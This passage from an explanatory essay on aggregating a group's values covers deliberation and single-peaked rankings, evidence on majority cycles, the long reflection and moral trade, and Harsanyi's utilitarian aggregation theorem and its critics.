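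Making sacrifices for something can also lead people to value it more. A town that has lived with extra burglaries for the sake of liberty may come to treasure liberty partly because of what it gave up. If so, the town did not yet value liberty this strongly when it voted, so its ballot was not a mistaken report of the value it holds now. In that case the plan's premise is false, although the vote may still be a reasonable place to start.

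Mongin describes a further difficulty, which other philosophers had raised. The outcomes that people rank are never final, because each has uncertain consequences of its own. Voters may give national income a large weight in the measure because they expect wealth to bring health or free time. Their votes then reflect factual beliefs, and their agreement on the measure could be as spurious as the agreement on the bridge. Limiting the measure to fundamental values would reduce the problem, but those values are often the hardest to measure.

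Surveys offer some evidence on whether voters have settled values. Hanson quotes Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's summary of early research on American voters. That research found that many voters did not know what they wanted the government to do, and that fewer than 20% had "real and stable" attitudes on electric power and housing. But Page and Shapiro found that public opinion as a whole was stable, coherent and reflective of "basic values and beliefs". People may therefore be more certain of their basic values than of particular policies, which is what the plan requires. This is not evidence that they could put exact weights on those values.

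*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes Peter McCluskey's suggested alternative, in which voters don't have to state any weights. Representatives would draw up a range of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and juries or the legislature would later decide a random sample of them. The official measure would be the one that speculators expected to predict those decisions most accurately. Jurors would therefore compare whole outcomes, including their drawbacks. But traders would be betting on value judgements as well as facts, and a jury of Ana, Ben and Carla could still produce a cycle unless discussion changed someone's mind.

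## Whether deliberation brings a group's values together

Voting rules take people's rankings as they are, but citizens writing a charter will argue about it first, and some will change their minds. They would hardly need a voting rule if they ended up unanimous, but that is a lot to hope for. Even without unanimity, discussion can help by simplifying the pattern of their disagreement so that majorities do not cycle.

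### Rankings that fit on one line

A group's rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Ana (LES), Ben (ESL) and Carla (SLE) each rank a different value last, so no order of the values makes their rankings single-peaked.

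Suppose a debate persuades Ben that liberty matters more than security, though he still puts equality first. His ranking is now ELS, and all three citizens' rankings fit the line equality–liberty–security. Ana and Carla rank liberty above equality, and Ana and Ben rank both liberty and equality above security. The town's ranking is therefore LES. The cycle has gone, although the three citizens still have different favourites.

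In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that this always works if the number of voters is odd. When the voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line, the median voter (Ana in the example) has as many people on her left as on her right. If her favourite competes with an option further to the right, she and everyone on her left vote for her favourite, because the other option is further from their own favourites. Together they are a majority. The same reasoning covers options to the left, so the median voter's favourite beats everything else. The remaining options still form a line, so repeating the argument gives a second place, a third, and so on.

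A shared line also leaves less room for tactical voting. Suppose the rule is to adopt the median favourite. Carla, whose favourite is at the right-hand end, could claim to favour something further left, but this could only move the median further from her real favourite. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that nobody can gain by lying under such a rule if everyone's ranking fits the line.

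### Agreeing on the question

Ben's change of mind brought the town closer to a common view of the question without giving it a common answer. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, calls a common view of the question *meta-agreement* and a common answer substantive agreement. People have meta-agreement when they see an issue along the same dimension, even if they prefer different points on it. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that theories of voting and theories of deliberation, which many people see as opposed, can be reconciled. Meta-agreement is central to the reconciliation because it is a more realistic goal for a debate than unanimity.

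List divides the process into three steps. People must identify a single dimension, agree on where each option lies along it, and then each choose a favourite point and rank the options by their distance from it. In a debate about energy, for example, people might come to see the choice as a trade-off between low cost and a clean environment. They would then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. List regards the second step as often factual and the third as a matter of individual rationality. The first is the hardest, because people have to agree on what is relevant, which is itself a question about values.

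When the options are values, the choice of dimension along which to order them can determine which one wins. If the three citizens keep their favourites, whichever value is in the middle of the order wins.

| Line | Ana | Ben | Carla | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality–liberty–security | LES or LSE | ELS | SLE | Liberty |
| Liberty–equality–security | LES | ELS or ESL | SEL | Equality |
| Liberty–security–equality | LSE | ESL | SLE or SEL | Security |

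If the citizens see the charter as a question of how far the council may interfere in people's lives, they might put liberty at one end, security at the other and equality in between, and equality would then win. Whoever persuades the town to see the charter this way has much the same power as someone who sets the order of the votes. The citizens may have good reasons for choosing one dimension over another, but those reasons will favour one value, so Ana and Carla have grounds to resist. Meta-agreement on fundamental values may therefore be almost as hard to reach as agreement on the values themselves.

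Partial agreement can be enough, however. List cites studies suggesting that majorities are likely to be consistent if about 75% of people, or even fewer, have rankings that fit the same line.

### What changed in deliberative polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect. They used nine *deliberative polls*, in which researchers interview a random sample of people and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with neutral moderators, and question experts who disagree. At the end they answer the original questions again.

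In the polls, between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted.

| Issues | Number of issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little discussed beforehand (Texan energy policies, sharing of property taxes in New Haven) | 7 | 49% | 63% |
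| Moderately discussed (goals of Texan energy policy) | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| Much discussed (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The share rose most on tax sharing, from 52% to 80%. The options there already had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The high starting figure for the much-discussed issues is less impressive than it looks, because each issue had only three options. With three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, some line will always fit at least two-thirds of people. Even Ana, Ben and Carla reach two-thirds with their original rankings.

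Although participants came to see the issues in similar terms, they did not generally move towards the same first choice. By one measure, agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

Participants may have copied their rankings from politicians they trusted, which could produce single-peaked rankings without much thought. But on the ten issues for which List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share with single-peaked rankings rose by 15 percentage points among participants who ended the weekend knowing more, and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that learning contributed, though well-informed participants may have differed from the others in other ways. An experiment in New Haven provides better evidence that the discussions themselves mattered. Half the groups discussed the airport first, and half discussed tax sharing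 first. Rankings on tax sharing became more orderly mainly around the time each group discussed it.

The energy goals come closest to a choice of values. In one poll, Texans ranked minimising cost, protecting the environment, ensuring an adequate supply, meeting everyone's basic needs and avoiding power cuts. Before the weekend, meeting basic needs beat every other goal in majority votes, and afterwards ensuring an adequate supply did. Even then, the best line fitted only 33% of participants. Most of these goals are means to other things, so learning how power stations work could change how people rank them. Such facts would do less to change how people rank liberty, equality and security as ends in themselves.

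The polls also had no majority cycle at the top before the weekend began, since on all thirteen issues some option already beat or tied with every other. The study is therefore good evidence that deliberation can make rankings more orderly, but it doesn't show a group resolving a cycle through discussion.

Not every kind of discussion helps, either. List mentions a study by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that like-minded people in a group can push one another towards more extreme opinions. A town meeting that only Carla's friends attend might well increase polarisation in this way. Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe further worries in *Deliberative Distortions?*, including that small groups can become too uniform or that some members may dominate the rest. Organisers of deliberative polls try to prevent these problems by assigning people to groups at random and using trained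 moderators. The political scientist James Fishkin, who helped to run the polls, argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (2025) that this kind of deliberation can reduce polarisation.

### How often majorities cycle

If cycles are rare anyway, a group may not need deliberation to avoid them. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in surveys covering 253 national elections in 59 countries. The surveys asked an average of about 1,730 people per election how much they liked each party or candidate, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the answers into rankings. They found no cycle that prevented an overall winner in 252 of the elections. The exception was Peru's 2011 presidential election, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. Only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates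 produced a cycle.

Voters' rankings were far from perfectly single-peaked, but they were close enough to avoid a cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 narrowly beat both the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks in pairwise comparisons. Fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 last of the three, so about 80% had rankings that fitted a left–right line. Only about 5% ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and a cycle would have required many more people to do so.

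Ranked ballots from real elections support the same conclusion. Todd and Volić (2026) report in *BallotRank* that one candidate beat each of the others in 99.6% of 538 elections in the United States and 98.7% of 1,070 in Scotland, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 small online polls. Some of the remaining polls had ties rather than cycles, and ties are more likely when few people vote.

These figures should be reassuring for large electorates choosing between parties, which voters are used to placing on a left–right scale, but they are weaker evidence about fundamental values. Liberty, equality and security have no such familiar order, and a voter who ranks parties is ranking combinations of values, policies and personalities. A committee drafting a charter is also more like a small online poll than a national electorate.

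### Riker's attack on the popular will

The political scientist William Riker thought that cycles undermined a common idea of democracy. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he applied the term "populist" to any theory on which public policy should reflect the will of the citizens. He argued that votes cannot reveal such a will. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, sets out the argument in five parts:

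1. Majorities can cycle.
2. When they do, whoever controls the agenda can determine the result.
3. Voters can always misreport their preferences, which hides what they really want.
4. Different voting rules can choose different winners from the same rankings.
5. It is therefore impossible to infer what voters want from the result of a vote, and even if a result were fair and accurate, nobody could know that it was.

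Riker still defended elections, as part of what he called "liberalist" democracy, in which voters need only be able to remove officials. But if results are arbitrary, voters may remove a good official as easily as a bad one, so the threat of removal gives officials little reason to behave well. Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*, also worries about other uses of Riker's argument, recalling an acquaintance who cited Arrow and Riker to support the view that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship.

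Mackie's main reply is that Riker mistakes what is logically possible for what usually happens. *Democracy Defended* (2003) argues that cycles, agenda control and tactical voting are not harmful, frequent or incurable enough to discredit democracy. If cycles are rare, agenda-setters can seldom exploit them. Mackie also rejects the inference from manipulation to ignorance. Even if people could manipulate any single vote without detection, it does not follow that they could do so for all votes.

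Riker allowed that discussion could prevent cycles by giving voters a common view of the political dimension, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues found the effect only on issues that had received little or moderate attention, but they argue that such issues can still be important. Mackie doubts that deliberation is the right answer to Riker, because whether it prevents enough cycles is an empirical question and other things may prevent them just as well. Barbaro and Kurella's results support his doubt, since they found hardly any cycles among ordinary voters, most of whom had not taken part in organized deliberation.

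The fourth part of Riker's argument holds up better. Mackie holds that the common voting rules usually agree when applied to real preferences. Barbaro and Kurella's results support him for the Borda count, whose winner also beat every rival one-on-one in 93% of cases. But in countries with proportional representation, the largest party did so in only 61% of elections. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won the presidency with the most votes, although the survey suggests he would have lost to each of his rivals one-on-one. Real electorates may therefore have a majority winner and still not elect it. This is a reason to choose voting rules carefully, but it does not make the popular will meaningless. Riker is right, however, that the three citizens in the original cycle have no majority view about which value should come first.

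### A long reflection for humanity

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a far larger deliberation, the *long reflection*, in which humanity as a whole would work out what is ultimately valuable. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its extinction to almost nothing, then reflect before doing anything momentous and irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. In an interview quoted in Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short time if humanity then survives for billions of years. His reason is that people have often been confident and badly wrong about morality. Aristotle was brilliant and took morality seriously, yet he defended slavery.

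Stocker doubts that humanity could ever start the reflection. Humanity might first need a world government to eliminate the risk of nuclear war, but whether to have one is the sort of question the reflection is meant to answer. So is whether to enhance human intelligence, which MacAskill thinks might happen before the reflection. This is a serious objection to preparations that nobody could undo. But the reflection would still be useful if humanity had already made some large decisions without ruling out the best futures.

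Stocker also doubts that the long reflection would last. Some 500 generations would have to give up benefits for distant descendants. Any group that expected to gain by exploring the galaxy first would have a reason to stop waiting, and the more likely it seemed that some group would do so, the less point others would see in waiting. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, also opposes the long reflection, largely because he thinks it would need a powerful world government. Fast enough computers might do the thinking in days, but Stocker points out that humanity would face the same dangers while building them.

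Finally, he doubts whether there is an answer to find. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in thinking that good ways of life can exclude one another. For example, nobody has managed to build a state on classical ideals without violating Christian ones. If he is right, even 10,000 years of debate would not identify a single best society, though it might still expose serious mistakes. Someone who thinks that Athens and Sparta each had virtues the other lacked can also think that both were wrong to keep slaves.

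### Whether people would converge

In the interview, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay he co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, is less optimistic. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, rough agreement on values is not enough, because people who differ slightly about what is good could each think the other's ideal future would waste most of that value.

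People already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought thinks this is weak evidence that they share fundamental values. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both support better hospitals, because health serves both aims. Once people are rich and healthy, the two will want different things. The first might seek undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the second would consider that a poor life.

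Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also not yet reflected much, and small differences between them could grow as they reflect more, just as two walkers who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

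The comparison with walkers is persuasive only if nothing draws them to the same place. If some moral arguments are much better than others, longer reflection could bring people together. Forethought considers two possibilities. If moral facts are independent of what anyone wants, people might discover them, but the truth could be so strange that few would want to act on it. If moral facts depend on people's attitudes, people would act on them more naturally, but those who start with different attitudes and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same result. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best. The argument about attitudes resembles the doubts about whether ideal advisors would agree. Forethought adds that even agreement would be of little use if people did not care about acting on it.

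The case against convergence is strongest for exact agreement, which a group would need if only a narrow range of futures were nearly as good as the best. If many different futures were nearly that good, much looser agreement would be enough. For example, a town can write a good charter without agreeing on which experiences are best.

### Trading instead of agreeing

Forethought puts more hope in compromise. People with different values can make *moral trades*, exchanges that each side believes will improve the world. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering. On a much larger scale, people with conventional ideas of a good society could have the Milky Way, while those who want to maximize total well-being could have the other galaxies within reach. Each group might then get almost everything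 it wanted.

The town could trade in the same way. Suppose the charter must settle two matters, police searches and street cameras. Ana wants to restrict both and Carla wants to allow both. Each scores how much she cares about getting her way on each matter.

| Case | Ana on searches | Ana on cameras | Carla on searches | Carla on cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different priorities | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
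| Same priority | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

If they toss a coin for each matter, Ana and Carla can each expect 5.5 in both cases. When their priorities differ, they can both do better by restricting searches and allowing cameras, which gives Ana 9 and Carla 8. When both care mainly about searches, whoever loses on searches gets only 2 or 3, so that person would do better to toss the coins. Forethought notes that people with similar concerns can therefore find it harder to trade than people with different ones. For example, two believers who both value worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

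Trade also creates opportunities for blackmail. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. Whether he pays or refuses, he may think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. Forethought regards such threats as a major danger, especially if great harms matter more than great benefits. A few powerful people could also leave most values out of the bargain, and a majority could ban something it hardly cares about but a minority values highly.

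The essay concludes that a mostly great future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade than from general convergence. These arguments helped to raise MacAskill's personal estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% to between 5% and 10% of what it could be.

A moral trade does not change either side's values. After the bargain, Ana still puts liberty first and Carla still puts security first. The town has agreed on searches and cameras without choosing a fundamental value. If a new kind of surveillance appears, the two will have to bargain again.

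### Treating disagreement as permanent

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would give up on convergence altogether. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, they criticise the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They object to the plan to build artificial intelligence around the values that humanity would supposedly reach in this way, but their argument applies to any group. The quilt image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly.

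Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to obtain a different but consistent geometry. They propose to treat disagreement as lasting and see what follows. They point out that many moral disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. For example, people disagree about whether fairness means equal shares or shares that depend on need or effort. Leibo and colleagues also fear that a search for the one correct set of values could become coercive, because it treats everyone who disagrees as mistaken.

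Persistent disagreement does not refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that have never existed, but it is a good reason not to make plans that depend on people agreeing soon. The comparison with geometry is also limited. Mathematicians can study any geometry they like without changing the shape of physical space, and a group cannot make its members' values converge or diverge by adopting an axiom. Leibo and colleagues partly accept this, since they say convergence should be studied empirically, not assumed.

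They argue that societies stay together through courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise, which let people cooperate without sharing fundamental values. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together as long as they follow the legislature's rules. Ana, Ben and Carla could likewise agree on a procedure for settling disputes and leave the order of their values out of the charter. But they would still need to share at least one value to justify that procedure.

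Leibo and colleagues reply that people need not accept an institution for the same reason, or for a moral reason at all. They may think it legitimate, benefit from it, fear punishment or just be used to it. Such acceptance may be enough to keep the peace, even if it does not justify the institution.

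## The argument that a rational group must maximise total welfare

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show that rationality alone settles how a group should rank its options, even if its members disagree about values and don't want to bargain over every dispute. If a group is rational about risk, and is indifferent between options whenever all its members are, it must rank its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi saw this as a defence of *utilitarianism*, the theory that the better of two outcomes is the one with more total well-being. The theorem is the strongest formal argument that the collectively optimal option is the one that maximises total welfare, because no total appears in its premises.

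### Measuring preferences with lotteries

Harsanyi relied on the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In their theory, a person ranks *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. Her ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also be continuous, which roughly means that no outcome is infinitely better than another. Finally, it must satisfy the mixing axiom, which textbooks call independence, though it differs from Arrow's condition of that name. Under this axiom, if she prefers lottery A to lottery B, she must also prefer a coin toss between A and any third lottery C to a coin toss between B and C.

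A person who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, and we can work out her utilities from her choices. Suppose Ana's utility is 10 for a charter that puts liberty first and 0 for no charter. If she is indifferent between a compromise charter and a lottery with a 60% chance of the liberty charter and a 40% chance of no charter, the compromise has a utility of 6. The choice of 10 and 0 was arbitrary, so her utilities form an interval scale. We can tell from them how she compares her own gains and losses, but not whether her gain from 0 to 10 is larger than Ben's.

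### Why the sum must be linear

The theorem concerns a fixed group and all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. In the version that Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark set out in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, it has three premises:

- Each member ranks the lotteries by expected utility.
- The group also ranks them by expected utility.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

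It follows that each member *i* has a weight *a<sub>i</sub>* such that the group ranks lottery *p* above lottery *q* exactly when

Σ *a<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) > Σ *a<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*(*q*),

where *U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) is that member's expected utility from *p*. Everyone must accept the same probabilities. When beliefs differ, the theorem gives way to impossibility results like those of Hylland and Zeckhauser.

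Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two citizens. Each thinks a charter that put the other's favourite value first would be no better than no charter.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Town's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty first | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equality first | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| No charter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 6 | 3 | ? |

The three utilities the town has freely chosen determine the fourth, its utility for the compromise. A lottery with a 60% chance of the liberty charter, a 30% chance of the equality charter and a 10% chance of no charter gives Ana an expected utility of 6 and Ben 3, the same as the compromise. Both are indifferent between the lottery and the compromise, so the town must be too. The town's expected utility from the lottery is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 12, so its utility for the compromise must also be 12, which equals Ana's utility plus twice Ben's (6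 + 2 × 3).

The general proof is similar. By Pareto indifference, the town's utility for a lottery can depend only on its members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two, and the town's utility must average in the same way. The only formulas that always preserve averages like this are weighted sums of the members' utilities, with or without a constant added.

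A town might want to give extra credit for equality. Suppose it values the liberty and equality charters at 10 each, and a compromise that gives each citizen 5 at 12 instead of 10. It would then probably value a slightly worse compromise, which gives each citizen 4.9, at nearly 12. The town would prefer this worse compromise to a coin toss between the two charters, which it values at only 10. But Ana and Ben would each prefer the toss, because each expects 5 from it. The LessWrong forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of conflict to argue against any separate term for equality.

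Someone who values equality can reply that the town already knows the toss will leave one citizen with 10 and the other with nothing, and that the loser will wish they had compromised. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions for lotteries. The conflict therefore shows what a group may have to give up if it values equality, but not that this is too much to give up.

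### How the theorem coexists with Arrow's

Arrow's theorem does not rule out such a ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that covers every profile, and his independence condition links the group's rankings for different profiles. Harsanyi started from one profile and asked what form the group's ranking could take, so the weights that suit that profile need not suit any other.

A rule that covers every profile would have to choose a scale for each person's utilities, and rankings of lotteries do not supply one. A natural proposal is to assign 1 to each person's best option and 0 to their worst, then add up the utilities for each option. But the result can depend on which options are on the list. Suppose Ana ranks liberty first, security second and equality last, while Ben and Carla put equality first, liberty just behind it and security far below. Liberty has the highest total when all three options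 are listed, but equality wins if security is removed, because liberty then becomes Ben and Carla's worst option and its utility for each of them falls to 0.

| Options | Liberty | Equality | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Liberty and equality only | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | – |

Removing security stretches Ben's and Carla's small preference for equality to fill the whole scale, so equality overtakes liberty. In 1977 Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved that this problem is general. With at least four options, Arrow's impossibility applies even to rules that use people's rankings of lotteries.

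This result came up in a debate about *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an artificial intelligence should act on humanity's idealised wishes. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous LessWrong post, argued that Arrow's theorem threatened the proposal and that Kalai and Schmeidler had shown that using utilities would not avoid the problem. The most popular comment, by Qiaochu Yuan, replied that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant. There is a good case for this view, because a machine built to serve the people now alive would need a rule only for their preferences, not for every set of preferences people might have had.

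Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if one added up everyone's utility functions. Another commenter answered that people's preferences do not determine the scale of the functions, and Yudkowsky agreed that the choice of scale was the big issue. He imagined splitting the gains from a trade with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If some calculation gave the machine a star's worth of paperclips for every small sentient being he gained, he would want to refuse, even if the trade left him better off. Harsanyi's theorem is more relevant than Arrow's but not much more helpful, because it does not determine whether that calculation uses the wrong scale.

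### A utilitarian rule from Arrow's conditions

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, derive a kind of utilitarian rule from conditions close to Arrow's. They let the group choose mixtures of options, such as lotteries or divisions of a budget, and do not require rankings of mixtures to be transitive. People may rank the basic options in any way. But each person must prefer one mixture to another exactly when, in her own ranking, an option drawn at random from the first is more likely to be above one drawn from the second than below it. Brandl and Brandt prove that, given mild background assumptions, only preferences of this kind allow a rule that treats everyone alike and satisfies strong Pareto and independence. Only one such rule exists, and they call it *pairwise utilitarianism*.

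In their example, 100 delegates rank four budget proposals. Majorities prefer A to B by 70 to 30, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 55 to 45. The rule resolves the cycle with a mixture of one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, which no other mixture beats. In Ana, Ben and Carla's original cycle, where every majority is two to one, the rule would give liberty, equality and security one-third each.

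A third of each might mean equal shares of a budget or an equal chance of coming first, which could break a deadlock but would not show which value matters more. The rule is also utilitarian only in a limited sense. For each pair of options, it adds +1 for each person who prefers the first and −1 for each who prefers the second, so a life-changing gain counts for no more than a trivial one. If people instead rank mixtures by ordinary expected utility, the same conditions allow equal treatment only when everyone divides the options into two classes, good and bad, in which case the rule is approval voting.

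### Diamond's fair lottery

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise, that the group should rank lotteries by expected utility. The table adapts his example and another from the philosopher John Broome. Each pair of numbers gives Ana's utility, then Ben's.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty first | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 |
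| Equality first | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a coin for the charter | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Share one fate | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the town gives its two citizens equal weight, all four options have an expected total of 10 and rank equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better than either charter because it gives both citizens a chance. That preference violates the mixing axiom. If the two charters rank equally, replacing one with the other inside the toss cannot change the toss's ranking, so the toss ranks equally with having liberty first for certain.

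In Broome's case, sharing one fate gives Ana and Ben the same prospects as the toss and also leaves them equal however the coin lands, so it looks better than the toss. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it is hard to construct a criterion that ranks the four options in this order. This makes it hard to turn Diamond's intuition about fairness into a rival theory.

A defender of expected utility can also count unfairness among the outcomes. Ben may be worse off if the town passes him over than if he loses a fair toss. If being passed over gives him −2 instead of 0, and the same is true of Ana, the toss has a higher expected total than choosing either of them outright, and it breaks no axiom. But this defence makes the theorem less informative, because a critic who thinks the formula neglects fairness can always redescribe the unfairness as a harm to somebody, and the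 formula then rules out very little.

Bargaining can lead to the same problem without any appeal to fairness. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Harsanyi's theorem imagined one agent that wants to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An arbitrator that must leave neither worse off cannot award the universe to either agent, since the loser's chance would fall from 30% to zero. It can toss a coin, which gives each a 50% chance. So it must prefer the coin toss to awarding the universe to either agent outright, which an expected utility maximiser cannot do. Another commenter suggested tossing the coin first and then building an arbitrator that serves the winner. That arbitrator would be rational in Harsanyi's sense, but it would no longer represent both sides.

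Giving up expected utility would not be enough to satisfy Diamond. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, keep only three weak conditions of impartiality and respect for individuals' prospects. They assume a single ranking of prospects that already includes comparisons between people, but this ranking may be incomplete, allow infinite differences in value and violate the mixing axiom. They prove that it still completely determines the group's ranking. In effect, the group compares lotteries as a person would if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. Someone equally likely to be Ana or Ben has a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 0 under every option in the table, so all four options still rank equally.

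This result helps defend Harsanyi against critics who find the axioms of expected utility too strict, but it also shows how much his conclusion depends on those axioms. Without the mixing axiom, the group's ranking need not follow a sum of utilities, and it can even look egalitarian where no risk is involved. McCarthy and colleagues recover the sum when they add that axiom, though a single number may no longer be enough to represent each person's utility.

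### Whether the total is a total of well-being

Amartya Sen raised another objection in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark later made it precise. Even if the theorem is sound, the numbers being added describe how people rank lotteries and may not measure how well their lives go. If Ana's and Ben's well-being were the cube of their utility, for example, the option with the highest total utility might not have the highest total well-being.

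| Outcome | Ana's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The group is indifferent between these outcomes, although one contains four times as much well-being as the other. It would prefer the equal outcome if it were even slightly better for either citizen. The cube is not an absurd assumption, since it means that Ana is cautious enough to accept a well-being of 1 for certain in place of a 50% chance of 8. A group could therefore satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises while giving priority to the worse off, which utilitarians are supposed to reject.

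Harsanyi never quite answered this. He accused Sen of accepting the utilitarian formula while refusing to call its terms welfare, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves offers a better defence. She argues that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so there may be no independent quantity for Harsanyi's utilities to misrepresent. In one of her examples, people moving cubic packages ask whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to length, area or volume. On her view, Harsanyi was likewise entitled to make "well-being" precise by tying it to choices between lotteries. Physicists did something similar with the word "mass" after relativity revealed two quantities where Newton's followers had seen one.

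If Greaves is right, Sen's objection is a dispute about words, as she says herself. But the choice of words affects what the theorem can prove. If well-being is defined as utility, how cautious a person is about risks in her own life determines how much the group should sacrifice to help whoever is worse off. Someone who thinks these are separate matters, because a person who gambles with her own life bears any loss herself while a group's choice can impose the loss on someone else, will regard the definition as the claim in dispute.

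### Where the weights come from

Pareto indifference alone doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive. A town that ranked lotteries by the negative of the sum of its citizens' utilities would meet all three premises, even though it would prefer lower total utility to higher. The strong Pareto condition rules this out, but it would still allow the town to give Ana's utility a million times as much weight as Ben's, which is close to dictatorship.

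The weights also depend on the units. If Ben's utilities for the two charters were 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 10, they would describe the same preferences, but the town would have to double his weight to keep its ranking. Sen pointed out that utilitarianism is supposed to apply the same weights whatever the utility functions are. So "equal weights" has no meaning without a way to compare Ana's units with Ben's. Greaves accepts this objection and concludes that Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

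In 1953, Harsanyi had offered a way to compare different people's units of utility. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility ranks societies by the average of the utilities she assigns to each position. She compares these utilities using her own preferences between, for example, being Ana in one situation and being Ben in another. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but did not let the observer gamble on society's basic institutions, and concluded that she would protect the worst-off. Even an observer who maximises expected utility can come arbitrarily close to the maximin criterion, which ranks societies by how well off their worst-off members are, if she dislikes risk strongly enough.

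The method works only if every observer would make the same comparisons. Harsanyi thought they would, but Greaves and Lederman report that later writers increasingly doubt it. Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's problem by taking the weights as given, but if people have different extended preferences, someone must aggregate those to find the weights, and a similar problem returns. Under the Unanimity Rule, for example, a single rational dissenter would be enough to leave Queen Victoria and an average Roman slave unranked, although most people would say that the queen was better off. Greaves and Lederman consider limiting which preferences people may have, and allowing "better off than" to be intransitive, before recommending that supporters of the method give up Arrow's independence condition instead. They themselves think other objections to extended preferences are fatal.

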